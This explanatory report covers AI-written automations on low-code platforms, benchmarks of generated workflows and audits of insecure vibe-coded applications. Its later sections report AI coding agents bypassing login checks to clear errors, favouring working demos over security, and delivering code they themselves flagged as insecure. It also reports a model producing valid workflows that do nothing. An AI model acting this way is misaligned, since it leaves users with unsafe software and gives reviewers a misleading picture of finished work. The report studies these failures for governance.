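# Governing AI-written automations on low-code platforms

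## What is an AI-written automation, and how does it reach production?

An AI-written automation is a script, business rule or workflow that a language model produces from a plain-language request, and that runs inside an organisation's systems without a person performing each step. It might reassign a departing colleague's support tickets, send a reminder about a late approval, or copy orders from one database to another. The requester describes the result they want, and the model writes the code or draws up the workflow diagram. Once someone switches the automation on, it acts on real records.

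The usual setting for an AI-written automation is a low-code platform, which is software that lets people build applications and automations mainly from forms, diagrams and ready-made parts. Examples include Microsoft Power Platform, Salesforce, n8n and ServiceNow, which large organisations use to run IT support and other internal services. Vendors marketed these products to non-programmers long before language models could write usable code, and many non-programmers adopted them. The Letter Two's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Gets the Power to Build Apps and Automate Workflows* (2025) put the monthly users of Power Platform at more than 56 million.

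A "citizen developer" is an employee who builds software for work without being a professional programmer. Citizen developers have always had to learn which table holds which records and what each part does. Marquez Ayala, Bechard and colleagues point out in *Fine-Tune an SLM or Prompt an LLM?* (2025) that even with an easy interface, building a workflow takes expert knowledge of the system behind it. A language model could supply that knowledge.

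Building software by instructing an AI in plain language is also called "vibe coding", a term that usually implies nobody reads much of the code. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Managing security risks in vibe coding* (2026) describes a back-and-forth in which the user gives instructions, looks at the output, offers feedback and decides what to accept. The agency generally advises matching oversight to risk, so a prototype that touches no sensitive data needs less oversight than a login system that handles secrets.

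### Scripts, business rules and workflows

A script is a list of instructions in a programming language. Someone might ask for one that puts every telephone number in the customer table into the same format.

A business rule is logic that the platform runs whenever a person or program creates, changes, reads or deletes a record. For example, a rule might prevent an expense claim above a certain amount from being saved without a receipt. On ServiceNow, a business rule is a script that differs from other scripts in that database events start it. ServiceNow now calls business rules a "classic" technique and encourages using workflows for new work, but many organisations still have business rules in production, the live system that holds real data and serves real users.

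A workflow, which several vendors call a "flow", consists of a trigger and connected steps. People usually see it as a diagram, while the platform stores it as structured data. One sample request in ServiceNow's *Exploring flow generation* (2025) is for a workflow that starts at midnight, goes through the past day's new problem records, sends the unassigned ones to a triage group and notifies the group. A workflow reaches other systems, such as email or a customer database, through ready-made links called connectors.

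### From a sentence to a workflow

Marquez Ayala and colleagues, who work at ServiceNow, built a tool that turns a written request into a workflow on their company's platform. Their example is a chore that most IT departments will recognise. "Every time a user becomes inactive", typically because an employee has left, the workflow should find the incidents assigned to that person and pass them to the person's manager. (An incident, on ServiceNow, is a record of something that has gone wrong and needs fixing.)

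The tool works in two stages. The model first outlines the steps in order, attaching to each one the words of the request it should carry out, and then fills in the details one step at a time. A model can't know in advance what a company has named its tables or which custom steps it has added, so at both stages a search component looks through the company's own installation and suggests candidates. For example, from the words about a user becoming inactive, the search returns the table of users, its column "active" and the value "false", and the model combines them into a trigger. A workflow of N steps takes at most N + 1 model calls, one for the outline and one for each step with details to fill in.

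The result for this request is short.

| Part | What it does | Data table |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Starts the workflow when a user's "active" field changes to false | User (sys_user) |
| Look up records | Collects the incidents whose "assigned to" field holds that user | Incident |
| Loop | Takes those incidents one at a time | None |
| Update record | Puts the user's manager in the "assigned to" field | Incident, with the manager's name from User |

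The request doesn't specify a loop, so the model has to infer that several incidents require several updates, and models sometimes miss such inferences. The lookup printed by Marquez Ayala and colleagues filters only by assignee, so it would return incidents closed years ago along with open ones. The requester may want that, since the request includes the word "all". But people use "all" loosely, and a workflow can match a request word for word and still surprise the requester.

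The request also doesn't specify the run-as identity, the account whose permissions the automation uses when it runs. According to ServiceNow's *Create a flow in Workflow Studio* (2025), the two main choices are the system user and the user who initiates the session, which is the default. In the example, the initiating user is whoever marks the departed employee as inactive, not the person who asked for the automation. If that user is a personnel clerk with no right to edit incidents, the trigger will fire but the reassignment will fail.

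ServiceNow's *Flow roles* (2025) describes a middle course, in which a workflow still runs as the user who started it, but with particular roles attached by the builder in place of the user's own. Builders can attach only roles they have access to, and cannot attach high-security roles such as admin. This setting takes seconds to choose and determines how much a faulty automation can reach.

A new workflow does not change any records at first, because the platform saves it as a draft and triggers only workflows that somebody has activated. The platform also blocks activation of any workflow that contains a placeholder, the empty step that ServiceNow's generator inserts when it cannot match part of a request to an available action. This check does not catch steps that the generator filled in incorrectly.

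### Build Agent, from prompt to deployment

Flow generation makes one workflow at a time. A more ambitious ServiceNow product is designed to build whole applications from a chat panel. *Build Agent* (2026) lists tables, screen components, scripts, workflows and tests among the things it can create or edit. The company's documentation describes how the product should behave but doesn't measure how it actually behaves.

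Build Agent was originally a tool for professional programmers. *What's New in Now Assist for Creator* (Vitollo, 2026) reports that in March 2026 ServiceNow made it available in ServiceNow Studio, the workspace of business analysts and citizen developers. The same release let it change platform-wide tables such as Incident, whereas before it could only work on separate custom applications. An automation that reassigns incidents needs that access because it writes to a table the whole IT department relies on.

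Suppose an administrator asks Build Agent for the inactive-user automation. The agent may begin by asking the administrator questions. Vitollo's samples include which roles need access and whether the new application should write to the shared Incident table. It then presents a task plan, and in Studio the administrator either selects "Approve plan" or continues asking for changes (ServiceNow, 2026).

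After approval, the agent writes or edits the files. In ServiceNow's *Build Agent workflow* (2026), users review the proposed edits, with summaries and diffs (comparisons of the old version with the new), before applying them. In the ServiceNow IDE, the programmers' environment, users inspect the code. In Studio, they look at the details of the generated application, and a change log lists the files that the agent created or changed. The standard procedure therefore does not direct Studio users to the code, although they are the least likely to read it otherwise.

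The next step is optional testing, in which the user prompts Build Agent to write tests for the platform's Automated Test Framework and then runs them. A sensible test here would deactivate a dummy user who holds two incidents and check that both are reassigned to the right manager. Because the same agent writes the automation and the test, both can contain the same misreading of the request.

The user then tells the agent to build the application, and the agent's changes go into an update set, a package of recorded changes that can be moved from one copy of the platform to another. ServiceNow's *Update sets and Build Agent* (2026) describes a checkpoint after each approved plan, with one update set per checkpoint, and the user can return to any earlier checkpoint during the session. Edits made by hand in Studio do not automatically go into the agent's update set, so an administrator who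 spots the overbroad lookup, corrects it by hand and then deploys only the agent's update set will deploy the original mistake.

Moving the package into production is a separate act, and until someone performs it the changes stay isolated from live applications.

Since September 2026, ServiceNow has also offered a companion product, Autonomous Engineer, that needs less supervision. According to ServiceNow's *Build Agent and Autonomous Engineer release notes* (2026), it asks the user about unclear requirements and proposes a plan. Once the user approves, it assigns a background agent to each item of work. The agents build in parallel, write and run the tests, and try to fix any failures. Items that need a person appear on a dashboard. The result is an update set ready for user testing or production.

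### Who may use Build Agent

ServiceNow has given different impressions of who Build Agent is for. An earlier entry in its app store advertised Build Agent in Studio as "reaching low-code and no-code builders for the first time". ServiceNow (2026) dropped that line when it rewrote the entry for the October 2026 release, and the documentation for the current platform release, called Brazil, states that using Build Agent requires the admin role.

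The two statements conflict less than they seem to, because the tool did reach Studio, where low-code builders work, but its presence there doesn't give them permission to use it. The release notes still mention making development available to "users at any level", which may be true of skill but is not true of access. Administrators, however, can try the tool easily because a trial version with 100 free interactions over 30 days has been active by default since the Brazil release.

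An office worker without the admin role can use flow generation, a narrower tool that requires ServiceNow's now.assist.creator role and any of the flow designer roles. A company can also let chosen employees develop or deploy applications without making them system administrators (ServiceNow, *Exploring Delegated Development*, 2026), but they still can't use Build Agent, which requires the admin role.

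### What Microsoft and Salesforce offer

Microsoft aims more directly at the ordinary employee. In Power Automate, the user types a description and the Copilot assistant suggests a trigger and one or more actions. In October 2025, Microsoft (2025) added two agents, App Builder and Workflows, to Microsoft 365 Copilot for customers in an early-access programme. Employees describe what they need in conversation. A year later, Moore (2026) announced in *Build apps, workflows, and agents together* that builders could make all three in one place, Copilot Studio. On 17 November 2026, Spataro (2026) reported in *Copilot at Microsoft Ignite* that Copilot Managed Runtime, a service for hosting and managing apps, was generally available and that a further feature, Code, was due within weeks.

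Salesforce's equivalent is in Flow Builder, its tool for drawing workflows. Salesforce's *How Agentforce Achieved Accurate Flow Generation Across 461 Billion Monthly Executions* describes how a language model converts plain-language instructions into the stored definition of a flow. Users can also change an existing flow by conversation or ask for a summary of its logic, according to MuleSoft, a Salesforce company. The summary is for colleagues who inherit a complicated flow.

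### The ordinary professional route

Professional programmers normally take a change through several steps before it goes live. A version control system, most often Git, records what changed and who changed it, and keeps the old version. A colleague reads the change. The team then runs it in a test environment, a copy of the system where a mistake harms nobody, and releases it at a chosen time with a way to undo it if something breaks. There is usually also an approval gate, where a named person must approve the deployment before it continues.

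AI-written automations can take this route too. ServiceNow's *Deploying what you built with Build Agent* (2026) describes a typical workflow in which a developer compares versions and confirms that the changes are ready, a deployment manager starts the approval process, and AI agents scan for problems such as exposed sensitive data. ServiceNow also sells Git integration, automated tests between environments, approval gates, and scheduled releases.

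The platform's basic Build Agent procedure lets one administrator write the prompt, approve the plan, glance at the change log and deploy without involving anyone else. ServiceNow's *Build Agent limitations* (2026) warns that AI-generated code needs human review for security and for the correctness of its access rules. It tells customers to use peer review and static checks, which they must set up and enforce themselves.

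Some of the checking along this route is automatic. In static analysis, a program inspects code, or a workflow's definition, without running it. A static check on the inactive-user workflow could detect from the stored definition alone that the lookup does not exclude closed incidents. Policy-as-code means writing an organisation's rules in a form that a machine can evaluate and enforce. For example, a rule could block every workflow set to run as the system user until a named person approves it. Much of this checking aims to find or contain vulnerabilities, which are flaws that let someone read, change or disrupt things they should not be able to.

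### AI that writes and AI that decides

Build Agent is an AI agent, but the inactive-user workflow it writes contains no AI once live. When a field changes, the workflow runs a lookup and gives some records a new assignee, and the same data will produce the same result next year. The model is used only to write the workflow. If the model put the wrong column in the workflow, every run will go wrong in the same way, and a person can find the error by reading the definition or running one good test.

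An automation can also call a model every time it runs. Salesforce lets builders put generative AI inside a flow's Decision element, the point where the flow branches. Its example is a customer service flow that reads an incoming email and picks the next action based on the email's sentiment and key phrases. In the running example, the workflow could use a model to read each incident and choose the best-placed colleague, instead of giving every incident to the manager. The stored definition would then hold little more than an instruction to the model, and nobody could tell from it who will receive which incident. Two near-identical incidents might go to different people. Anyone who can file a ticket could also influence the choice, because they write the text that the model reads.

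Whether an automation calls a model when it runs doesn't depend on who wrote it. A programmer can build a workflow by hand that calls a model, and a model can write one that never does. Moore similarly distinguishes deterministic workflows from agents that "reason, adapt, and act", and presents the ability to combine them in a single solution as an advantage of Copilot Studio. Combining them complicates the checking. Inspecting a fixed workflow before release can establish much of what it will do, but where a model makes some of the decisions, part of the checking has to happen while the automation runs.

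## How often does the AI build the workflow that was asked for?

An automation can have no vulnerabilities and still change the wrong records. For example, a workflow that reassigns a departed employee's incidents might run with modest permissions and expose no data, but send the incidents to the wrong manager. A security reviewer would not catch this error, so researchers measure correctness separately from security. They have mostly measured it on workflows, not on scripts or business rules.

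More than nine in ten workflows from the best AI builders now run, at least when the builder starts from a detailed specification. Much less is known about how often they do what the user wanted, because few researchers have measured it. The best scores in the two main attempts were 60% and 55%, both from models that are now at least a year old.

### Five tests of a generated workflow

The loosest test is structural validity, which means that the platform can read the workflow. A workflow fails this test if it has an "else" branch with no "if" before it. A stricter test compares the trigger and steps with those in a reference workflow that a person wrote for the same request. Researchers can also compare the inputs, such as the table a step reads and the value it looks for. Without a reference, they can run the workflow, usually with stand-ins for outside services, to see whether it finishes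 without an error. The last test is whether the user gets the result they wanted, which somebody has to check by looking at what changed.

The inactive-user workflow can pass all of these except the last. Suppose the model builds the version that Marquez Ayala and colleagues printed, and that version is also the reference. The structure is valid, and the trigger, steps and inputs all match. A trial run on a dummy user with two open incidents finishes without an error and moves both to the right manager. Then a real employee leaves after six years, and the workflow reassigns every incident that person ever closed as well as the open ones. If the requester wanted only the open ones reassigned, hundreds of old tickets now list the manager's name even though someone else resolved them.

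Comparison with a reference has a further weakness, because a small difference on paper can be a large one in practice. ServiceNow's researchers use a score called Flow Similarity, or FlowSim. They draw each workflow as a tree and count the edits needed to turn one tree into the other (the "tree edit distance", or TED). Bechard, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *STARFLOW*, give the formula:

FlowSim = 1 − TED / (|F| + |R|)

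Here |F| and |R| are the numbers of nodes in the generated tree and the reference tree. If both have ten nodes and the generated trigger waits for "active" to become true instead of false, the trees differ by one edit, and the unweighted score is 1 − 1/20, or 0.95. But this workflow would take incidents away from people whose accounts had just been reactivated. A model that sensibly left out closed incidents would lose points for differing from the reference.

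FlowSim is still of some use. Marquez Ayala and colleagues asked domain experts to grade 30 generated workflows, and the grades had a correlation of 0.78 with the FlowSim scores.

### What went wrong in 2025

The early studies are now mainly of historical interest, but they document the kinds of mistakes well. Marquez Ayala and colleagues further trained Mistral Nemo, a small model with 12 billion parameters, on about 2,300 workflows and compared it with larger models that were given only a long prompt. The small model's FlowSim scores were about 10% higher on average. For 108 requests from expert users, 17.3% of the workflows built by GPT-4o and 12% of those built by Llama 3.3 70B had obvious structural errors.

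Most of the errors came from the models rather than from the search component that suggests the steps. When the researchers gave the models every step they needed, scores for the outline rose by about four points at most.

At ServiceNow, Bechard and colleagues set a different task, turning a sketch of a workflow into a working definition. GPT-4o's workflows had an average similarity to the reference of between 0.7 and 0.8, depending on whether inputs were counted, but only 28% had the correct trigger. Some of the lost score comes from wrong names. A model that writes "create_user" for a step that the platform calls "create_a_user" gets no credit for it. This strict scoring seems reasonable because the platform would not recognise the step either.

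The error analysis compares how three models handled the same blackboard sketch. Llama 3.2 11B chose the wrong trigger and an unrelated table, and added an email that wasn't in the sketch. GPT-4o got the trigger and most of the steps right, but it dropped an "else" branch and used a generic activity table when it couldn't tell which table the sketch referred to. A version of the Llama model with further training on ServiceNow workflows got the logic and the tables right. The benefit of that training did not carry over to an older platform, where the specially trained models scored between 0.18 and 0.24 on 60 workflows, below both GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

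Business-process software often stores workflows in BPMN, a very wordy standard file format that models have seen little of in training. In *FLOW-BENCH*, IBM's Duesterwald, Huo and colleagues (2025) tried to make the task easier by having the model write a few lines in Python syntax, which deterministic code then converted to BPMN. One three-step workflow took 148 characters in Python and 3,151 in BPMN. On 101 small building tasks, each an instruction to add, delete or replace something, Mistral Large produced exactly the expected result 83% of the time and Llama 3.1 8B 19% of the time. The researchers had removed the triggers from their data, so these scores don't measure whether a workflow would start at the right moment.

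### Chat2Workflow

None of those studies ran the finished workflows, but *Chat2Workflow* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did. It used Dify, a platform on which people connect ready-made steps, many of them calls to AI models. The researchers collected real workflows, wrote 79 instructions from them and attached three test cases to each, for 237 in all. Fifteen models attempted each instruction three times.

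Scoring has two stages. To pass, a workflow must be in the right format, import into the platform, use the inputs and outputs named in the instruction, and contain the task's essential steps. To resolve a test case, it must also run and produce output that meets every requirement. GPT-5.1 judged the parts that fixed code could not check, and human reviewers unanimously accepted 93% of the resolve-stage verdicts they examined.

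| Model | Pass rate (%) | Resolve rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 80.17 | 60.20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71.31 | 47.96 |
| GPT-5.2 | 67.51 | 47.40 |
| GLM-4.7 | 69.20 | 46.55 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 57.81 | 36.00 |
| GLM-4.6 | 62.45 | 35.02 |
| GPT-5.1 | 47.26 | 34.46 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 51.48 | 32.07 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 43.46 | 27.43 |
| Kimi K2 Instruct | 36.29 | 24.61 |
| Qwen3 235B | 40.93 | 24.47 |
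| Qwen3 32B | 36.71 | 19.13 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 42.19 | 19.13 |
| Qwen3 14B | 27.43 | 12.38 |
| Qwen3 8B | 13.92 | 6.61 |

Every model resolved fewer cases than it passed. The gap was widest for GLM-4.6, at 27 points.

Zhong and colleagues sort the failures into four kinds. Format errors are slips such as an unclosed bracket. Graph errors are faulty connections between steps, such as a step that nothing leads to or one that uses the output of a later step. Semantic errors come from misinterpreting what a step does or accepts. Consistency errors are mismatches between the workflow and the user's intent, or between parts of the model's own answer. In one case, GLM-4.6 used two steps that were missing from its own list of selected steps.

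Real users change their minds, so each task ran for two to four rounds, with each new instruction modifying the existing workflow. Most models did worse as the rounds went on, with the steepest drop early. A version that could retry up to five times and automatically repair the four most common mistakes raised GPT-5.2's resolve rate by 6.05 points and GPT-5.1's by 4.78, but roughly half the cases remained unresolved.

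These workflows take in text or files and return text or files. A bad one might produce a poor study plan, but it does not change the company's records. The scores are therefore evidence about building workflows in general, but only indirect evidence about automations like the inactive-user example.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MCPGen*, found a similar gap in 100 projects adapted from public n8n templates. Gemini 3 Flash Preview scored 88.5% at reassembling workflows from shuffled steps. When models had to write the second half of a workflow and the program to run it, the best, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, produced something that ran in 57 of the 100 projects, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 15. The most common problem, accounting for 32% of the 743 failures that left a usable trace, was a step receiving data in a form it did not accept. Each model had one attempt and saw no error messages,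 which is a harder condition than most commercial builders impose.

### Valid workflows that do nothing

The clearest evidence that a workflow's validity is a poor guide to its usefulness comes from IBM's Concert Workflows, a low-code platform for IT departments. In *Evaluating LLM Trade-offs for Enterprise Automation*, Wrenn, Raykov and colleagues (2026) tested six models on 29 prompts based on real users' requests, such as finding and closing cloud security groups that leave certain ports open. They compared an old system that generated the whole workflow at once with a new one that builds it in pieces.

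The new system produced far more valid workflows than the old one. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b did best, at 97.8%. But when the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 judge whether the valid workflows satisfied the request, gpt-oss-120b came last, satisfying 2 of 29 prompts. It had often produced a workflow containing only a comment that the necessary actions were unavailable, which counted as valid. Under the old system, the same model had produced fewer valid workflows but satisfied 7 of the prompts.

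Llama 4 Maverick came first, judged to have built the requested workflow for 16 of 29 prompts (55.2%). The exact percentages deserve little weight because the researchers had not yet compared the judge's verdicts with those of human experts, and all six models date from 2025 or earlier. But structural checks could not have exposed gpt-oss-120b's failure.

### Models released since mid-2026

Workflows built with newer models almost always run. *Scaffold, Fill, Verify* (Chaves, Novais and Calvache, 2026) compared two builders at Digibee, whose platform connects business systems. Both builders use Claude Sonnet 5.5 and the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5. The comparison, from November 2026, used 67 cases, mostly from customer projects. In each group, 93% to 100% of the workflows were valid and ran without an error. Typical workflows had dozens of steps, compared with four in the inactive-user example.

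These figures are impressive, but the researchers caution that passing does not mean a workflow does what the customer needs, since each test followed one favourable path and used mock services. A stricter test found problems in 26 of the builds that passed, such as a connector that had failed without reporting an error or empty data being sent to another system. GPT-5.2 also rated how fully the workflows covered their specifications, giving average scores between 0.60 and 0.74 out of 1. Chaves and colleagues call this a weak measure because nobody checked it against human ratings.

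The builders also worked from long specifications. The median specification in each group was between 8,000 and 16,000 characters and came with an outline of the branches and loops. By contrast, the request for the inactive-user workflow is under 120 characters.

The tests that check the final result on the latest models use a slightly different task. *AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026) has AI agents do office work directly in simulated applications and grades only whether the right data ends up in the right systems. In April 2026 the best models scored below 10%. On Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard*, Gemini 4 Neon now scores 68% in marketing and 59% in sales, while GPT-6.2 Astra has the best score in human resources, at 43%.

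*AutomationBench-AA*, a separate version of the benchmark, gives credit for each objective that a model completes without breaking a rule. When Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced it in July, Claude Fable 5 led with 48.6%. Gemini 4 Neon now leads with 79.3%. That model completes about 94% of objectives if rule violations are ignored, so much of its shortfall comes from objectives it completed while breaking a rule.

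Agents' scores don't carry over directly to stored workflows, because an agent can look at each record and adjust as it goes, whereas whoever writes a stored workflow has to anticipate every case. Still, progress has been so rapid that the 55% and 60% from the older studies probably don't describe the newest models.

### Errors that better models will not remove

Format errors, broken connections and mismatched data should keep getting rarer, because better models make fewer of them and ordinary code can fix many of the rest. When Chaves and colleagues told the model to avoid a recurring structural defect, the defect came back or moved elsewhere. A program they wrote to correct it stopped it from recurring.

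Better models should also be better at working out what a request implies. "Lookup incident tasks and close them", an example from Marquez Ayala and colleagues, implies a loop, as the inactive-user request does. A capable model can infer the loop because only one reading makes sense. But wrong table names will become rarer only to the extent that the builder can search the company's own system.

Some requests, though, lack necessary information. *Natural-Language Workflows Are Not Software Yet* (2026) gives the example of a hospital workflow that retrieves a patient's medical record if the risk score is high, then cross-checks the patient's use of services. The second step may need the record for every patient, but the instructions only call for retrieving it in high-risk cases, so someone has to decide what happens to the others. The inactive-user request also doesn't specify what to do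 with closed incidents, or with an employee who has no manager on file.

Benchmarks tend to leave out ambiguous requests. Zhong and colleagues kept only instructions that a person could turn into the intended workflow without ambiguity. That is a reasonable way to grade models fairly, but the scores provide little evidence about errors caused by incomplete requests, which an office worker with one sentence in mind is especially likely to write. A better model may detect the missing detail and prompt the requester for it, as ServiceNow's Build Agent sometimes does. The requester still has to know the answer, and may never have thought about closed incidents.

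## How often is code that AI writes for non-specialists insecure?

A requester who didn't think about closed incidents probably didn't think about attackers either. Ordinary use rarely reveals vulnerabilities, because people who use an automation as intended don't try to break it.

The best evidence comes from public web applications written almost entirely by AI. In the largest audit, 91% of the applications had at least one vulnerability that two reviewers judged exploitable. There is much less evidence about small office scripts, and apparently none about how often AI-written business rules and workflows on company platforms are insecure.

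### Nine office scripts

The study closest to an office worker's situation is very small. Kahn and Hastings (2026), in *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, asked ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Google Gemini for the same three Python scripts. One collects product names and prices from a web page, one emails everybody on a list, and one sorts new files into folders. They ran each prompt once and kept the result, assuming an office worker would do the same. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, then reviewed the nine scripts.

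The review produced 45 findings, which Claude Code merged into 17 classes of vulnerability. Nine classes appeared in code from all three assistants, and 14 in code from at least two. Kahn and Hastings conclude that the risk comes from the kind of task and hardly depends on the choice of assistant.

One flaw is that the web script fetches any address it receives, so an outsider who can supply the address could make it fetch a page that is available only inside the company's network. This flaw, called server-side request forgery, scored 9.3 out of 10 on a standard severity scale. The email script copies names from a list into messages without checking them, so someone who can edit the list can alter or redirect a message. The file-sorting script reads its destination folders from a settings file, so anyone who can change that file can make the script put files where they don't belong.

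Each of these attacks requires someone other than the user to control an input. An employee who types a shop's address into a script on their own laptop gains nothing that their browser doesn't already give them. The attacks become a risk when the script runs on a server that takes requests from other people, or when the list is on a shared drive. Kahn and Hastings assume a workplace with shared drives and an attacker who already has an ordinary user account. They describe their severity scores as a reasonable worst case.

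Kahn and Hastings's main claim is that every script contained exploitable vulnerabilities, but their method cannot establish that. The review prompt told Claude Code to list no more than five issues per script, and it listed 45 across nine scripts, the maximum possible. It might have found dozens of flaws in each script, or it might have included doubtful ones to reach five. The test included no carefully written script to show whether good code would get a shorter list. The 17 classes of issue also include dead code (code that never runs), which is more a maintenance problem than a way for an attacker to get in. Kahn and Hastings acknowledge that nobody confirmed the findings by hand or attempted an attack.

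The prompts also help explain why the assistants' results agreed. One prompt asked for a script that takes a user-supplied address and another for a script that reads its folders from a settings file, so all three assistants had to build the features that create the risk. The study is reasonable evidence that AI assistants leave out checks that nobody asked for, but it is still unclear how often this makes an office script dangerous.

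### Two hundred live applications

Deng, Fan and Meng checked their findings much more thoroughly in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026). They searched the code-sharing site GitHub for traces of Claude Code and of Lovable, a service that builds web applications from conversation and was already known for a serious database flaw in the sites it generated. From 74,800 projects, they kept 9,041 applications in which AI had made the first contribution and at least 90% of all changes and lines of code. About 96% were web applications, and 984 of those were online. The researchers audited a random 200.

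Two AI agents, each given two sets of security instructions, examined every application and produced 11,150 reports. Merging duplicates and dropping flaws that AI had not introduced left 2,125 candidates. Another agent then traced whether an attacker's input could reach each flaw and tried a harmless probe on the live site, which reduced the number to 1,287. Finally, two researchers independently examined each remaining case and kept the 1,186 that both judged exploitable.

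Of the distinct flaws that the AI auditors reported, 44% were not confirmed when checked. Kahn and Hastings's 17 classes were not checked in this way, and some of them might not have been confirmed either.

Of the 200 applications, 182 (91.0%) had at least one vulnerability, and the median vulnerable application had six. Deng and colleagues rated 65.77% of the vulnerabilities Critical or High, the two most severe of their four levels. The largest category was broken access control (28.58%), in which software fails to check that a user is allowed to see or do something. It affected 64% of the applications, including a health-care provider's site that exposed a large amount of customer information. The next largest categories were injection (16.78%), in which text from a stranger runs as a command or as part of a web page, and faulty login and identity checks (14.84%).

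The audit probably didn't miss much. Two outside security researchers reviewed 20 of the applications without seeing the audit's results and found no flaws it had missed. On a practice application with a published list of flaws, the audit's method detected 95.7% of them.

Bigger applications had more vulnerabilities, but small ones had more for their size.

| Lines of code | Applications | Vulnerabilities per application | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines |
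|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5,000 | 15 | 2.13 | 0.85 |
| 5,000 to 8,000 | 78 | 4.31 | 0.67 |
| 8,000 to 20,000 | 83 | 6.28 | 0.53 |
| Over 20,000 | 24 | 12.38 | 0.22 |

This matters for automations, which are usually shorter than any of these applications. A short program has fewer places for a mistake, but its code is not necessarily cleaner.

Deng and colleagues selected projects by how much of the code AI had written, and had no information about the people giving the instructions. Some of those people were surely programmers, so the 91% is not a rate for non-specialists alone, though non-specialists seem unlikely to have done better.

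### How the flaws got in

To work out how each vulnerability arose, two of the researchers read the code, its comments and its change history. They identified eight failure modes in three classes. Memory defects come from security tasks that the agent lost track of, objective defects from putting a working product ahead of a safe one, and knowledge defects from requirements that the agent or the user didn't recognise.

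| Class | Failure mode | Example | Share of vulnerabilities (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Incomplete change propagation | A new access check protects new parts of the application but not 11 older ones | 9.3 |
| Memory | Forgotten obligations | A note says to add password checking later, and nobody does | 4.2 |
| Objective | Demo-oriented design | Secret login tokens get a trivial disguise that is "for demo" | 14.7 |
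| Objective | Function-fix side effects | A login error disappears because the agent adds a way round the login | 8.4 |
| Knowledge | Insecure instructions | The project's own guide asks for a secret key to be hidden with a simple letter-shifting cipher | 0.8 |
| Knowledge | Hallucination | The code calls an encryption function that does not exist | 1.1 |
| Knowledge | Hidden security rules | The code puts outside text into a web page without making it harmless first | 55.5 |
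| Knowledge | User-dependent security | The agent expects the user to keep backup files private, and the user publishes them | 6.1 |

More than half of the vulnerabilities broke a rule the user had never stated, such as checking permissions on the server. The missing requirement about closed incidents is a similar gap, but a requester may eventually notice that old tickets have been reassigned. A missing permission check has no visible effect until someone exploits it.

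The researchers then tested what might prevent these flaws. They picked 70 of the vulnerabilities, leaving out hallucinations because they are hard to reproduce. They restored each project to its state before the flaw appeared and asked an agent to do the same job again. Each job ran three times under each of eight conditions, for a total of 1,680 runs. The baseline condition used the mid-range model GPT-5.6 Terra with a short, non-expert prompt, and every other condition changed one thing.

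| Condition | Runs in which the flaw came back (%) |
|---|---|
| Prompt says the code should be ready for production | 11.0 |
| Agent has an added set of security instructions | 11.9 |
| Prompt asks for well-structured code | 22.9 |
| Prompt asks the agent to review its changes | 23.8 |
| Baseline | 25.7 |
| Stronger model (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 26.2 |
| Weaker model (GPT-5.6 Luna) | 39.5 |
| Detailed prompt with technical instructions | 45.7 |

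In Deng and colleagues' study, two changes cut the rate of insecure code by more than half, two had effects small enough to be due to chance, and the stronger model did no better than the baseline. These results don't fully support their conclusion that nearly all of the conditions help.

The most surprising result is in the last row. Based on records of the runs, the researchers attribute it to the agent following detailed instructions literally and using less of its own judgement about security. They advise users not to supply technical details they don't fully understand. An office worker who copies an expert-looking prompt from the internet may therefore get less secure code than one who asks in plain words. Kahn and Hastings used expert-looking prompts, which specified a Python version and particular code libraries.

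The two successful remedies reduced different flaws. Asking for production-ready code cut violations of hidden security rules from 24.2% of runs to 6.1%. Adding security instructions made no difference to forgotten obligations, which occurred in 28.6% of runs with or without them. In 22% of the combinations of flaw and condition, three identical runs did not all give the same result, so chance also affected the outcome.

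The 25.7% is not an estimate of how often AI writes insecure code, because every job in the experiment had already resulted in a security flaw once, and the researchers looked only for that original flaw, not for new ones. The figures are useful for comparing the experiment's conditions. *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026) also makes such a comparison, using 400 web applications.

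### Models can recognise many of their own flaws

In 90 of the 434 runs where the flaw came back, the agent mentioned the security risk but still delivered the insecure code. It often added a warning or a comment instead of fixing the problem. Such warnings are of little use to someone who doesn't read the code.

Morkonda, Selim and Assal (2026), in *Security of LLM-generated Code*, found the same behaviour in older tools. They gave 81 prompts to seven AI tools, including GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Amazon CodeWhisperer, and checked the resulting 567 Python snippets for 12 types of flaw. They counted 995 vulnerabilities. CodeWhisperer had the lowest rate, with at least one flaw in 73% of its snippets, compared with 85% to 90% for the other six tools. Those rates are high partly because the prompts came from a collection designed to elicit the 12 types of flaw, so they don't show how often the tools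 write insecure code for typical requests.

Morkonda and colleagues state that language models can identify vulnerabilities in their own code, and ask why the tools don't check it before answering. Their evidence for this ability is suggestive. They used GPT-4o to look for half of the flaw types, and it flagged many flaws in code that GPT-4o had written. One snippet included a comment that described the code as "HIGHLY insecure in a real application". But the researchers did not measure how often a model catches its own mistakes.

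In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) asked agents to review vulnerable code that the agents had just written. The agents, which ran on models including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases. The code was in C and C++, and the flaws concerned memory, so the exact rate may not apply to office scripts. Still, the result shows that agents can recognize many of their own flaws when asked to review their code, even though they don't reliably avoid them while writing.

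That study mainly examined how agents copy flaws from a project's existing code, which they read to match its style. In C and C++ projects, the share of secure results was 35.4 percentage points lower when similar code nearby was insecure than when it was secure. Insecure code nearby had a much smaller effect on new web applications, lowering the share of correct and secure results by 3.4% on average compared with having no similar code nearby. The web result is probably the better guide to what would happen on a company platform, even though years of old business rules there would give agents plenty to copy.

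### The 45% figure

According to Morkonda and colleagues, Pearce and colleagues tested an early version of GitHub Copilot and found vulnerabilities in about 40% of its snippets. That result is now only of historical interest.

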